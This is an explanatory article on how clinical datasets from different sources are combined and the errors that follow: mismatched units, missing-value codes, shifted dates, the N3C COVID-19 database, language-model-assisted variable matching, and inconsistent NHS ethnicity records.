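# Data dictionaries and the risks of combining clinical datasets from different sources

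## What a data dictionary records and how clinical datasets are combined

A clinical dataset is a collection of patient records, such as diagnoses, test results, prescriptions or scans. Developers of medical AI train their models on these datasets. One hospital seldom has enough patients for this, so developers often combine records from several sources, which may be hospitals, practices, registries, surveys or public files. Each source has its own way of defining, measuring and recording data.

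A data dictionary lists each variable in a dataset with its definition, unit, allowed values and codes for missing data. If someone merges two datasets without reading both dictionaries, or if a dictionary is missing, the merged file can look complete but be wrong.

### Where clinical data come from

Most clinical data are collected for purposes other than research. An electronic health record is the digital record a care provider keeps to treat and bill a patient. *Electronic Health Records as Source of Research Data* (2023) explains that research is a secondary use of these records. This accounts for many of the gaps in them, since a doctor treating a sprained ankle, for example, has little reason to ask about smoking.

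The purpose of an insurance claim is to get payment from an insurer. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026) point out in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* that a claim shows that a laboratory did a test and what the test cost, but only the health record contains the result. Both work at ConcertAI, a company that assembles cancer records from many American providers.

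A registry follows people with one particular disease. It can give researchers a large group of similar patients, but it includes nobody without the disease for comparison, according to Galaxy Training Network's *Making clinical datasets FAIR* (2023), a tutorial on sharing clinical data. Clinical trials collect the data needed to answer a question about a treatment, which may be a lot or very little. In a research cohort or health survey, researchers decide beforehand what to measure and try to measure it the same way for everyone. Hospitals and research groups also post X-rays and other scans online for software developers, sometimes with little information about the patient beyond a disease label.

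The source of clinical data can affect which patients appear to be ill. *Assessing the harmonization of structured electronic health record data to reference terminologies* describes a check of three organisations that supply health data, in which the share of patients with a given condition or related item differed greatly depending on the kind of record used.

### A dictionary entry for one blood test

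Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, so doctors use its level to judge how well the kidneys work. The American public health agency CDC measures it in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which examines a sample of the US population. The agency's documentation for 2017 to March 2020 supplies everything in this entry:

| Part of the entry | Content |
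|---|---|
| Variable name | LBXSCR |
| Definition | Creatinine, refrigerated serum |
| Unit | mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) |
| Specimen | Blood serum, stored at 2–8 °C |
| People eligible | Examined participants aged 12 and over |
| Method | Enzymatic test on a Roche Cobas 6000 analyser |
| Range | 0.25 to 14.97 |
| Lowest detectable level | 0.10 |
| Missing-value code | "." (934 of 10,409 people) |
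| Change | New analyser from the 2017–2018 survey cycle |

This entry gives the range of results that the laboratory found. Other dictionaries give an allowed range instead, so that software can reject an impossible value when someone types it in. NHANES also has a second variable, LBDSCRSI, with the same results in micromoles per litre (µmol/L), the unit common outside the United States. CDC calculates these values by multiplying the original results by 88.4.

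The line about the analyser matters as soon as anyone combines survey years. CDC reports a comparison of 248 blood samples on the old and new machines, which gave this equation:

new reading = 0.9515 × old reading + 0.066

The correction for creatinine is small. An old reading of 0.60 becomes 0.64, and an old reading of 5.00 becomes 4.82. For the liver enzyme AST, the two machines differed by about 18% on average. A researcher who combined the survey years without the equations would see a shift in the nation's liver test results in 2017 that came only from the change of machine.

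Even careful documentation can contain errors. The same CDC document lists blood urea nitrogen, another kidney test, in mg/dL in the list of variables but in g/dL, a unit a thousand times larger, in the table of detection limits.

### Codebooks, common data models and provenance

Many people use "codebook" and "data dictionary" to mean the same thing. NNLM's *Data Dictionary*, a reference page for American medical librarians and researchers, explains how the two differ in REDCap, a widely used program for collecting research data. REDCap's data dictionary is a file that defines the database's structure, and its codebook is a version for people to read. A codebook may also include how many people gave each answer, according to DDI Alliance's *Create a Codebook*.

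A common data model, such as the widely used OMOP, is a fixed set of tables and codes. Data from different sources are translated into the model so that the same analysis can run on all of them. The model specifies the form data must take after translation, whereas a data dictionary describes the data as they are in one dataset.

Provenance is the record of where, when, how and why data were collected and later changed, and by whom. Some of it may be recorded alongside the dictionary, as the analyser change is in the CDC document. It can also be stored with each result. At ConcertAI, every corrected laboratory record includes a log of what the software changed, the earlier value and the reason, so that a later user can undo the change.

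A dictionary cannot show whether the values are right, who is absent from the dataset, or why a doctor ordered a test. Kumar, Arnold and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, which combined kidney-disease records from the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. In Japan a patient may enter hospital simply to be tested for chronic kidney disease. The record then shows a hospitalisation for kidney disease, just as it would for a patient whose kidneys were failing. A correct definition of the variable would not reveal the difference, so interpreting the record takes someone who knows how Japanese hospitals work.

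Some datasets have no dictionary, as Abbasizanjani, Torabi and colleagues (2023) found with some sources of laboratory results in the United Kingdom (*Harmonising electronic health records for reproducible research*).

### Pooling, linkage and federated analysis

Pooling combines records of different people from different sources into one dataset. Kumar and colleagues' kidney project put the records of 1,857,593 patients from five sources into a shared format. Privacy restrictions kept one American source out of the pooled analysis, so the team had to report that source's results separately. The main danger of pooling is that a difference between sources can be mistaken for a difference between patients.

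Record linkage means joining records about the same person held by different sources. Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *OpenSAFELY*, linked the family-doctor records of 17,278,392 adults in England to death registrations, and found 10,926 deaths related to COVID-19. They matched people by a code derived from their National Health Service numbers. Such data are pseudonymised, which means that codes replace names but someone with further information can still tie a record to a person. A wrong match adds one patient's history to another's record. Even correct matches make people easier to recognise, because they add details about each person.

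In a federated analysis, researchers run the same analysis at each site and combine the results, which are all that leaves the site. Abbasizanjani and colleagues prepared about 100 variables for 3.2 million people in Wales to match those for more than 56 million people in England. Each nation's records stayed in its own secure data environment, a controlled computer system where approved researchers can analyse records but not remove them. Staff check results before releasing them, and for some of the data they must withhold any count between zero and ten.

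This arrangement protects patients better than copying their records to a central file. It also makes mismatched definitions harder to spot, since a researcher can typically access only one of the environments and must rely on documentation for the other.

### Harmonisation, step by step

Harmonisation means converting variables from different sources to shared definitions, codes and units. Pooled and federated analyses depend on it, and linked records often need it. Each step can introduce new errors.

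Combining datasets starts with matching their variables, but variables with the same name can have different definitions. A Paris hospital defined a "former smoker" as anyone who had quit before their COVID-19 symptoms began. Van Westen-Lagerweij, Meijer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are smokers protected against SARS-CoV-2 infection (COVID-19)?* that this could include someone who smoked the day before. If another hospital requires a year without cigarettes, a merged "former smoker" column would mix two definitions.

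The next step is to map diagnosis codes, because hospitals use different coding systems whose codes do not correspond one to one. Kumar and colleagues grouped codes under shared labels, so that E11.34 in one system and C100112 in another both became "type 2 diabetes". This grouping drops whatever detail the original codes held about complications.

A code can also be wrong from the start. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson give the example of a result coded as a platelet count, the number of clotting cells in the blood, but reported in a unit of volume. The result is actually the average size of the platelets. Anyone who trusts the code and ignores the unit will give a model platelet sizes labeled as platelet counts.

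Someone then has to convert the units. Kumar and colleagues list eight units for creatinine in their sources, including mmol, which is a unit of amount, not concentration. Where a source gave no unit, they inferred one from the spread of the values. For instance, haemoglobin results between 3 and 22 had to be in g/dL.

The ConcertAI team automated this kind of reasoning for 6.34 billion laboratory results. The share with the right unit, according to the team's reference table, rose from 73.1% to 99.7% after correction. This is a large gain in consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy, because the team used the same table to guide the corrections and to score them. A wrong guess would count as a success if it fell inside the plausible range. Conversion tables also need checking. An example row in the published article gives the factor for converting g/L to mg/dL as 1, but the correct factor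 is 100.

Missing values cause some of the worst errors, because each source marks them differently. NHANES uses a full stop. The laboratory records behind *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* had a zero for each unavailable result, and the researchers had to remove those zeros before calculating anything. In a study of illness and marriage, the researchers' code counted people who had left the study as divorced. Correcting the error lowered the published divorce figure from 32% to 6%, according to Retraction Watch's *Divorce study felled by a coding error gets a second chance* (2015).

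The last step is to remove duplicates. A patient who attended two hospitals may appear twice in a pooled file. If both copies stay, the patient is counted twice, and one copy may end up in a model's training data and the other in its test data. If the matching rule is too loose, it will merge the records of two different people.

### A small example: creatinine and smoking

Suppose two hospitals pool their records. Hospital A reports creatinine in mg/dL and Hospital B in µmol/L. When nobody has asked a patient about smoking, Hospital A leaves the field blank, but Hospital B's system fills in "no". An analyst stacks the two files because the column names match.

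| Patient | Creatinine in merged table | Smoker in merged table | Actual creatinine, mg/dL | Actual smoking history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | no | 0.9 | Does not smoke |
| A2 | 1.4 | yes | 1.4 | Smokes |
| B1 | 80 | no | 0.9 | Does not smoke |
| B2 | 124 | no | 1.4 | Smokes; nobody asked |

Patients A1 and B1 are alike, as are A2 and B2, but in the merged table each pair looks very different. The average creatinine comes out at 51.6 instead of about 1.15. The software gives no error message because it checks only that 80 is a valid number and "no" is a valid answer. A model trained on this table could tell the hospitals apart perfectly from whether creatinine is above 20. If Hospital B treated sicker patients, the model could appear to predict illness when it was only detecting the unit of measurement.

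A simple range check would catch the creatinine error. The highest result in NHANES was 14.97 mg/dL, while the median in *Biochemistry Data.Blood biomarkers (lab)*, from the China Kadoorie Biobank, a large Chinese cohort, is 62 µmol/L. An upper limit of 15 mg/dL would flag both of Hospital B's patients. Dividing their results by 88.4 converts them from µmol/L to mg/dL.

A range check will not find the smoking error, because the resulting values are plausible. Suppose each hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom smoke, but Hospital B asks only 600 of its patients about smoking. If smoking is equally common among those it asks and those it doesn't, Hospital B records 120 smokers and 880 non-smokers, counting the 400 patients it didn't ask as non-smokers. Its smoking rate appears to be 12% instead of 20%. Nobody can tell from the merged file which of those 880 patients said no and which were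 not asked.

People with no recorded answer often differ from the rest. In *Invitation strategies and participation in a community-based lung cancer screening programme*, 438 people who replied to an invitation had no smoking code in their family doctor's records, and 209 of them (48%) said that they had smoked. The figure will not hold everywhere, because these people lived in deprived areas and had been offered lung checks, but it is far too high to justify treating a blank as "no".

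A problem similar to the one in the invented example occurred early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A study of 1,590 patients from 575 Chinese hospitals put 93% of them in a single category, "never/unknown" smokers. According to one reviewer, the unknowns arose because many patients had been too ill to answer. Van Westen-Lagerweij and colleagues noticed that only 3 of the 24 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were recorded as having ever smoked, although smoking causes up to 80% of cases of that disease. Data like these helped spread the false idea that smoking protects against COVID-19.

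The error can also exaggerate a link. *Association of smoking status with hospitalisation for COVID-19* compared COVID-19 patients at one British hospital trust with patients who had caught other respiratory viruses a year earlier. The summary record lacked smoking status for 7% of the COVID-19 patients and 75.4% of the comparison group. Treating the blanks as "no" would have hidden 23 current smokers in the comparison group but only six among the COVID-19 patients, so smoking would have looked more strongly linked to COVID-19 than it was.

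Filling in a missing value can be acceptable if the researchers say so and keep the original data. Williamson and colleagues assumed that the 720,923 adults with no smoking record did not smoke. They stated this assumption and repeated the analysis without anyone whose smoking status or body mass index was missing. The estimated risk of COVID-19 death for current smokers, relative to people who had never smoked, changed only from 0.89 to 0.91. However, of the 233 studies in *The association of smoking status with SARS‐CoV‐2 infection, hospitalization and mortality*, 159 did not make clear whether the remaining patients had never smoked or had no data.

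Mistakes in combining clinical data create three risks for an AI model and the people whose records it uses. Bias is a systematic error in the model's results, and it may affect some groups of patients more than others. Loss of validity means the model's test results no longer show how well it would work on new patients. Exposure means someone can identify a patient from the combined records, or learn something the patient had not agreed to reveal.

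## Hospital records from 67 American institutions in one COVID-19 database

The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) is a research database that pools electronic health records from health systems across the United States. The National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), part of the National Institutes of Health, runs it. N3C includes records of people with a positive COVID-19 test or certain diagnosis codes, plus about two people without a positive test for each of them. In *Real-world effectiveness of early nirmatrelvir/ritonavir initiation*, Makkar, Hansen and colleagues (2026) count more than 8.6 million COVID-19 patients and 13.1 million others, from 83 institutions.

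N3C publishes its mapping tables and code, and its staff can trace each row back to the site that sent it. But a researcher who knows only how N3C defines body temperature, for example, cannot tell which sites sent any temperatures. Some sites sent none, and their patients' records are in the same tables as everyone else's.

### From four data models to one

Many American hospitals had translated their records into a common data model before the pandemic. *Research informatics and the COVID-19 pandemic* (Bookman, Cimino and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 60 research centres, in which those using such models supported three on average. The main models do not work together readily, and translating between them takes so much labour that few institutions had tried. N3C accepted records in four models (ACT, OMOP, PCORnet and TriNetX) and converted them all to OMOP. Records that arrived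 in one of the other three models had therefore been translated twice, first at the hospital and then at N3C.

Information can be lost before it reaches N3C, because a hospital's data model may have no place for something its staff recorded. For instance, some sites using ACT at first had no way to report vital signs such as temperature and heart rate.

*Data Life Cycle*, by Hong, Laraway and colleagues, describes how N3C then processes each site's files. The site sends them with a manifest, a short file giving its data model, the expected number of rows and whether it has altered any dates. N3C's software checks the files against the rules of the site's own model. It converts empty text fields to nulls, the standard database mark for "no value", so if a site used empty fields and nulls to mean different things, that distinction is lost. The software also discards any row that refers to a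 missing row in another table, such as a test result for a patient who is not in the file.

Early in the pandemic, hospitals made up their own names and codes for the new COVID-19 tests, so N3C matches those names to LOINC, an international coding system for laboratory tests. Clinicians and vocabulary experts review each new match. A search by code will miss any test whose name has no match.

The software then translates the remaining terms. It uses a fixed table for short lists such as sex and race, and builds a new table for the diagnoses, drugs and tests in each submission. OMOP draws on more than 8 million concepts, according to the review *Clinical Research Informatics*, so it is easy to pick one that is close but wrong. Some entries have no good match. Cook and colleagues (2022) found that 20.7% of N3C's race data did not conform to the standard.

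Even correct codes may be too coarse or too inconsistent for a given study. Khodaverdi, Price and colleagues (2022), in *An ordinal severity scale for COVID-19 retrospective studies*, wanted to grade N3C patients on a World Health Organization scale. That scale separates patients who get oxygen through a mask or nasal prongs from sicker patients on high-flow oxygen or non-invasive ventilation. The team had to merge the two levels because institutions coded oxygen treatment too differently and staff often entered oxygen orders whether or not the patient needed them. A model trained on the merged scale could not learn to tell the two groups apart.

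Dates also caused problems. In *Seeking EHR Guidance*, Kostka asked OMOP users how sites could fill in missing end dates, and explained that the other three models have looser rules about date fields than OMOP does. Without an end date, nobody can tell how long a treatment lasted. OMOP also joins two courses of a drug into one if the gap between them is 30 days or less. This makes sense for someone who collects blood-pressure pills every month, but it could turn two short courses of a hospital drug, given three weeks apart, into one long one.

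Before releasing the data, N3C removes codes for serious medical errors, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, because events this rare could identify a patient. As a result, nobody can use the released data to count those errors.

N3C's best safeguard is comparing sites with one another. Staff look for abnormal patterns, send each site a scorecard every two weeks and withhold the data of any site that fails key checks. This feedback led to repairs. For example, vital signs became available from a number of the ACT sites. N3C went offline in September 2025 while the government renegotiated its contract, and it reopened on March 2, 2026, according to Case Western Reserve University's *N3C Platform has Officially Reopened*. It is now expanding to other diseases but has accepted no new COVID-19 data since October 2025, according to N3C (2026), so researchers will have to work around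 whatever faults remain in the COVID-19 records.

### Working out missing units

A laboratory result is hard to interpret without a unit, and 41% of the records that sites sent to N3C had none. In *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements*, Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022) worked on a table of more than 3.1 billion measurement records from 55 sites. They grouped related tests into 52 variables, chose a standard unit for each, and wrote formulas to convert other units to it. After clinicians had reviewed every formula, the team applied them and deleted any result outside an accepted range.

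If a site had given no unit for any of its results on a particular test, the team compared those results with the pooled results from all sites. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Let F(x) be the share of the site's results at or below some value x, and G(x) the same share for the pooled results. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two at any x:

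D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

Suppose a hospital sends creatinine results between 50 and 130 with no unit. Nearly all pooled results in mg/dL are below 15, so D is close to 1 and the hospital's unit is very unlikely to be mg/dL. Dividing the results by 88.4, which converts µmol/L to mg/dL, puts them between 0.57 and 1.47. D then falls sharply, so the hospital almost certainly reports in µmol/L.

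Bradwell and colleagues inferred a unit for 78.2% of the records that lacked one. If 41% of records in the whole table lacked a unit, about 9% of all records still had none afterwards. For tests without missing values, the team harmonised 88.1% of the values.

The clinicians' review guards against a wrong conversion formula, and the range check removes impossible results. The team also compared the distribution of results with inferred units to the distribution of results with units recorded by the sites. As with ConcertAI's corrections, agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, because the method chooses units by how well the distributions agree. A better test would be to hide some known units and count how often the method recovers them.

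The method should work best when the possible units give very different numbers, as they do for creatinine. It is riskier when the numbers overlap and a site's patients are unusual. For example, a children's hospital that records weight in pounds could produce figures similar to adult weights in kilograms. Hong and colleagues explain that N3C also infers a new unit when the values look wrong for the one a site stated, so a mistaken inference could overwrite a correct record. The range check could also reject genuine results from the sickest patients, who tend to have the most extreme values.

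This kind of inference is easy only with a central database, because no analyst in a federated analysis can compare one hospital's results with all the other hospitals' results.

### Could the records support a study of remdesivir?

Sidky, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Data quality considerations for evaluating COVID-19 treatments using real world data*, examined whether N3C's records were good enough for a typical drug study. They planned a hypothetical study of remdesivir, an antiviral given by drip, in adults who entered hospital with COVID-19 between March 2020 and September 2021. They prepared the data as if to estimate whether the drug worked, but stopped short of making the estimate. They reported six problems: differences in what sites record, missing values, vague drug records, unreliable treatment dates, gaps in medical history, and outcomes that hospital records do not show.

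A fair comparison of treated and untreated patients must account for how ill they were, which requires vital signs and laboratory results. Across the 67 sites, the share of COVID-19 inpatients with at least one recorded body temperature ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 41.4%. The hospitals with the lowest shares presumably did take temperatures, but some used a data model that could not store them, and others used one that could but still sent very few.

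The team first dropped sites with more than 70% of data missing across five basic measurements: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and body mass index. This left 26 sites. They then excluded any site that had moved its dates by more than a week, and any site whose laboratory data were unusually incomplete or varied unusually from month to month. This left 15 sites, with 43,462 of the original 307,193 patients.

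The article gives two figures for the remaining sites, 15 in its results section and 12 in its methods section, and does not explain the difference. The 12 may refer to a stricter selection for the treatment comparison, or it may be left over from an earlier draft. The article's later breakdown of patients by medical history still adds up to 43,462, so the published results are based on the larger group.

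Even the 15 best sites had large gaps. Creatinine was missing for 57.2% of patients and the white blood cell count for 65.4%, although both are common hospital tests. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that helps predict death from COVID-19, was missing for 96.8%. Doctors tend to order that test for sicker patients, so a model may learn to predict severity from whether a result exists. Sidky and colleagues therefore advise against deleting patients with incomplete records. They suggest methods such as multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values based on the patient's other data, then combines the results.

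Sites often recorded drugs by name alone, with no dose or route. They did this in 88.5% of remdesivir records, which did little harm because remdesivir has a standard dose and only one route. They also did it in 40.9% of dexamethasone records, where the missing dose matters more because the steroid's effect depends heavily on it.

The length of treatment was harder to establish. Doctors normally give remdesivir for five or ten days, but 55% of treated patients appeared to have received it for only one. Deaths and early discharges did not account for this. The probable explanation is that most one-day entries came from billing records rather than a log of doses. More than 80% of them were labelled "Inferred from claim" in the provenance field, which records where each entry came from. One site supplied 73% of the one-day entries, but excluding it would have removed 36% of all the remdesivir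 patients from the study. Without the provenance field, a researcher could easily have concluded that most patients stopped treatment after a day.

The gaps in medical history are a more serious source of bias. American patients often see a family doctor in one health system and go to hospital in another, and N3C may have records only from the hospital. Sidky and colleagues divided the patients by how far back their records went:

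| | No earlier visit | 1–23 months of history | 24 months or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12,523 | 9,784 | 21,155 |
| Median age | 59 | 60 | 65 |
| Recorded high blood pressure | 45% | 59% | 74% |
| Recorded chronic kidney disease | 13% | 22% | 35% |
| On a ventilator or artificial lung at admission | 19% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| Died in hospital | 14% | 11% | 11% |

The patients with no history were younger and seemed healthier, yet they were about twice as likely to need a ventilator at admission, and more of them died. Some had been healthy. Others had illnesses that a doctor elsewhere had recorded, or that no doctor had diagnosed because the patients had poor access to care. A model that treats "no record of kidney disease" as "no kidney disease" would group all these patients together and could learn that chronic illness protects against severe COVID-19. The smoking example in the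 previous section involved the same mistake.

N3C reliably captured only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later could be counted as a survivor. Linkage to outside death records has since largely solved this. Few sites recorded where patients went on discharge. Some sites copied a patient's past diagnoses into the record for each day of the stay, which could make one old heart attack look like several new ones.

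### Shifted dates

American privacy law lets researchers use a "limited data set", which leaves out names but may keep real dates. N3C offers a limited set with the dates of care and full postcodes, and a more heavily protected de-identified set with shifted dates and shortened postcodes, according to NCATS's *N3C Data Access Requirements* (2025).

To make the de-identified set, N3C picks a random number of days for each patient, up to 180 in either direction, and shifts all of that patient's dates by it. This preserves the intervals between events, so a five-day course of remdesivir still lasts five days. But the calendar dates are wrong, and a patient admitted to hospital on February 1, 2021 could appear to have been admitted on any day from August 5, 2020 to July 31, 2021.

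This would hardly matter for many diseases, but during the pandemic half a year could separate two variants of the virus or two standards of care. The United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, so the shift could move a patient from February 2021 back to a time when no vaccine was available. Researchers comparing treatments without the true dates could attribute an improvement to a drug when it came from something else.

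Sidky and colleagues knew this and used the limited set, which should have had true dates, but they found that some sites had shifted their dates before sending them. Their cut-off of one week was a compromise, since an error of a few days matters little when comparing one phase of the pandemic with another.

Researchers could find these sites through the manifest, which includes a column for the largest shift a site applied. N3C's *Getting & Managing Data Access* shows researchers where to find that column. Someone who read only the definition of the limited set would have had no reason to check.

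Such declarations can also be wrong. *The Detection of Date Shifting in Real-World Data* (2023) describes a way to test for shifted dates using the data alone. In the United States, routine check-ups almost never take place at weekends, so if a site's check-ups are spread evenly over all seven days, somebody has moved the dates. The researchers applied this and similar tests to organisations in the TriNetX research network. At 22 of the 76 they began with, the results conflicted with what they had on file about date shifting. They then contacted the organisations and excluded five that did not reply. Of the remaining 71, 28 confirmed that they shifted dates, 39 confirmed that they did not, and four stayed unresolved. A site that moves dates by whole weeks will pass the weekday test, but looking for routine visits on Christmas Day can catch this.

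Shifting dates is a reasonable way to protect patients. All of Us, a large American research programme, states in its *Data Curation Questions* that it moves every participant's dates back by up to a year in one tier of its data. N3C had difficulty because its sites had different policies on shifting dates within a dataset that was supposed to have real ones. Since N3C already makes a shifted copy, the simplest remedy would have been for every site to send true dates and leave the shifting to N3C. A site unwilling to do that could have supplied only the de-identified set.

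### Whom the remaining sites represent

Dropping 52 sites made the hypothetical study more trustworthy in one respect. It left better measurements of how ill the patients were, so a difference between treated and untreated people is more likely to come from the drug. Sidky and colleagues defend their strict criteria for this reason, and they are probably right for a study of whether remdesivir works.

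But removing those sites also removed 86% of the patients. The article describes the 43,462 patients it kept but not the 263,731 it excluded, so a reader cannot judge how the two groups differ. There is reason to think they might, since N3C already had too many urban patients and too few rural ones compared with the census, and its rural sites varied in their resources. *Building a collaborative ecosystem across the IDeA-CTR networks* explains that much of the rural coverage came from research centres in states that receive extra federal support. These centres differed in how ready they were to take part, and a shared team helped them with mapping and data quality. If sites with fewer technical staff send less complete data, a rule based on completeness will tend to remove the patients N3C worked hardest to include.

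A hospital with excellent bedside records could still fail the test if its data model did not include vital signs. The study would then have excluded its patients.

Excluding individual patients has similar effects. Makkar and colleagues used N3C to study Paxlovid, a COVID-19 antiviral taken at home. Body mass index was missing for 10% of treated patients and 33% of untreated ones, which suggested that the two groups differed in other ways. The team therefore kept only patients with a recorded value, and also required a recent kidney test and at least a year in the health system. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out people who rarely see a doctor. The finding that treatment roughly halved the risk of hospitalisation or death applies most directly to people in regular care.

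To limit this damage, Sidky and colleagues recommend starting with the patients whose histories are most complete, then adding the less complete groups one at a time to see whether the result changes. Reporting the age, race, region and hospital type of every excluded patient would also help. If a model is intended for use across the country, good results at the 15 best-documented sites are weak evidence that it will work at the other 52. Repairing a site's data, as N3C did with the ACT vital signs, avoids the choice.

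### Matching variables with language models

N3C's staff and volunteers built about 2,000 of its mappings by hand before automating the process. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether language models can do some of this work by reading data dictionaries and proposing which variables match.

The quality of the dictionary limits what any such tool can do. *Evaluating language model embeddings for Parkinson's disease cohort harmonization* found that variable names alone often gave too little information about what had been measured, so the researchers used the dictionaries' descriptions instead. *Automated Data Harmonization in Clinical Research* also matched variables from three American cohorts by their descriptions, without using any patient data.

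In *Large Language Model–Assisted Semiautomated Data Harmonization Pipeline*, Kim, Liang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an older model by the time the article appeared, to match 884 survey questions from eight health projects to a shared set of questions. Without human review, an average of 13.3% of the matches were wrong or missing. Review lowered the average to 4.1%. The error rate in the worst project fell from 30.2% to zero, but in another it stayed at 10.9%. Using the model cost $11.44 for all eight projects.

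These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers left out the matches that had no single right answer, which are the hardest ones. For most projects, people made the answer key by correcting the output of an earlier language model, so some shared mistakes may have survived. The questions came from surveys, so the study did not test laboratory results or units. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier system that matched medication codes between two institutions with 91.0–97.5% accuracy, but laboratory codes with only 59.1–75.8%.

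The model missed valid matches more often than it made false ones. Missed matches are harder for a reviewer to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. The researchers found that they overlooked more errors as the model's output grew longer and got better results by checking small batches.

Some of the mistakes would seriously damage a merged clinical file. In one project the model left out the codes −77 for "don't know" and −88 for "prefer not to answer". If those codes stay in a numeric column, software will treat them as real values. The model also confused questions about past and current COVID-19. Other problems came from the dictionaries themselves. Two projects both numbered the American states from 1 to 51, but 10 meant Florida in one and a different state in the other, because only one of them placed Washington, D.C. in alphabetical order. A reviewer who checks only that both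 variables are called "birth state" will approve the match, and most of the people in the file will be assigned to the wrong state.

Newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but someone who knows the subject still has to make the decisions that depend on the study's purpose. For example, one project asked about heart attacks and heart failure, while the shared set asked about heart disease in general. Another measured depression with a different questionnaire. Two projects used an identically worded follow-up question about skipping meals, but one asked a wider group of people, so the percentages are not comparable.

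A reviewer also has to look at the data. Someone who compared only the dictionaries would have accepted the temperature variable at all 67 N3C sites, including those where it contained no temperatures. For *A benchmark of text embedding models for semantic harmonization*, two curators matched the variables of seven Alzheimer's studies by hand and checked every match against the patients' actual values.

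## Ethnicity records combined from different health services

A range check can catch a creatinine result in the wrong unit but not a wrong ethnicity, because every ethnicity code on the list is plausible. Developers depend on this field when they check a model for bias. *Addressing bias in big data and AI for health care* (Norori, Hu and colleagues, 2021) points out that failures in particular groups of patients are hard to notice unless someone looks for them. Developers usually look for them with a fairness audit, which compares a model's errors in different groups, but if the ethnicity column is wrong, the audit puts patients in the wrong groups.

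The best evidence comes from England. The National Health Service (NHS) has ethnicity records from both general practices and hospitals for most of the population, and researchers have compared them with each other and with the census.

### Filling the gaps with hospital records

*Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records* (Pineda-Moncusí, Allery and colleagues, 2024) covers 61.8 million people registered with English general practices. The practices had recorded an ethnicity for 83.3% of them, and adding hospital records raised this to 93.9%. Recording used to be much less complete. *Completeness and usability of ethnicity data in UK-based primary care and hospital* (Mathur, Bhaskaran and colleagues, 2013) reports that only 27.1% of patients in a British database of general practice records from 1990 to 2012 had a recorded ethnicity.

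The 3.8 million people who still had no stated ethnicity were younger than the rest, and 59% of them were male. In this group, 6.7% had a diagnosis of high blood pressure, compared with 15.3% of those whose practice had recorded an ethnicity. People who rarely see a doctor are not often asked their ethnicity. An audit that excludes people with no stated ethnicity will provide little evidence of how a model performs on patients with sparse records.

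Combining ethnicity records from different health services can reduce the number of missing values without making the data more accurate, so counting missing values is not enough to judge the combined file. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* (Razieh, Powell and colleagues, 2025) compared NHS records with the same people's answers in the 2021 census. One of the NHS sources was a national file that combines general practice and hospital records. It covered more people than the practice records alone but agreed no better with the census, and for some groups agreed less well, because the hospital records used to fill the gaps were less accurate.

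Agreement varied enormously between groups. The table gives the share of people with each recorded ethnicity who chose the same one in the census, across the NHS sources that use the category:

| Ethnicity in NHS records | Same answer in the census |
|---|---|
| White British | at least 96% |
| Bangladeshi | at least 93% |
| Pakistani | at least 87% |
| Indian | at least 83% |
| Chinese | at least 80% |
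| Black African or Black Caribbean | 70–86% |
| Any other ethnic group | at most 25% |
| Other Black | at most 19% |
| Gypsy or Irish Traveller | at most 6% |

The census is an imperfect standard, since a parent may answer for a child and people sometimes change how they describe their ethnicity. But it is compulsory and asks people to describe themselves.

Comparing group totals would not have revealed these errors. "Other Black" made up about 0.4% of people in the practice records and 0.5% in the census, but most of the people in one group were not in the other. The totals were close because the number of people wrongly placed in the category roughly matched the number wrongly left out.

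### Disagreement about the same person

Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues found conflicting codes for 38.0% of the 46.8 million people with an ethnicity in their hospital records. Ignoring "not stated" reduced the figure to 19.0%.

*Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording in NHS primary care* (Andrews, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) compared practice and hospital records in OpenSAFELY, the platform behind the study of COVID-19 deaths described earlier, using five broad ethnic groups. The two sources agreed for 93.5% of patients who had an ethnicity in both, but this average mainly reflects White patients, who were the majority. Agreement was 96.9% for White patients and only 34.8% for those whose practice had recorded them as Mixed.

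Hospitals also overuse the "other" categories. *Ethnicity coding in English health service datasets* (Scobie, Spencer and Raleigh, 2021) found that 24% of inpatient records in London had one of these codes, compared with 8.8% across England. This overuse produced misleadingly high COVID-19 rates for "other" groups, because researchers divided the inflated hospital counts by the smaller number of people who chose those categories in the census.

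### Who fills in the field

Quayle, Jones and colleagues (2023) asked 22 people who worked with NHS data how ethnicity gets into the records (*Qualitative interviews to understand methods and systems used to collect ethnicity information*). Some patients fill in a form themselves. Others answer a member of staff, who picks the nearest category. If the answer is unclear, staff may guess or use the patient's country of birth. One interviewee suspected that staff are less likely to ask people who look White British.

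The NHS data dictionary distinguishes between two kinds of missing answer. "Not stated" means that the patient was asked but declined or could not choose, and "not known" means that nobody asked or the patient was in no condition to reply. Some hospital staff find the question awkward and enter "not stated" without asking it, so some records marked "not stated" should be marked "not known".

Staff have little incentive to correct a guess about a patient's ethnicity. The Office for National Statistics (2023), the agency that runs the census in England and Wales, reported that NHS quality checks and payments reward complete records, whether or not they are accurate. Staff also copy old entries into new records, so three identical entries may all come from one guess.

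Software can also set the value. In N3C, automatic translation may turn an outdated race code into "no matching concept" (Cook, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022, *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity*).

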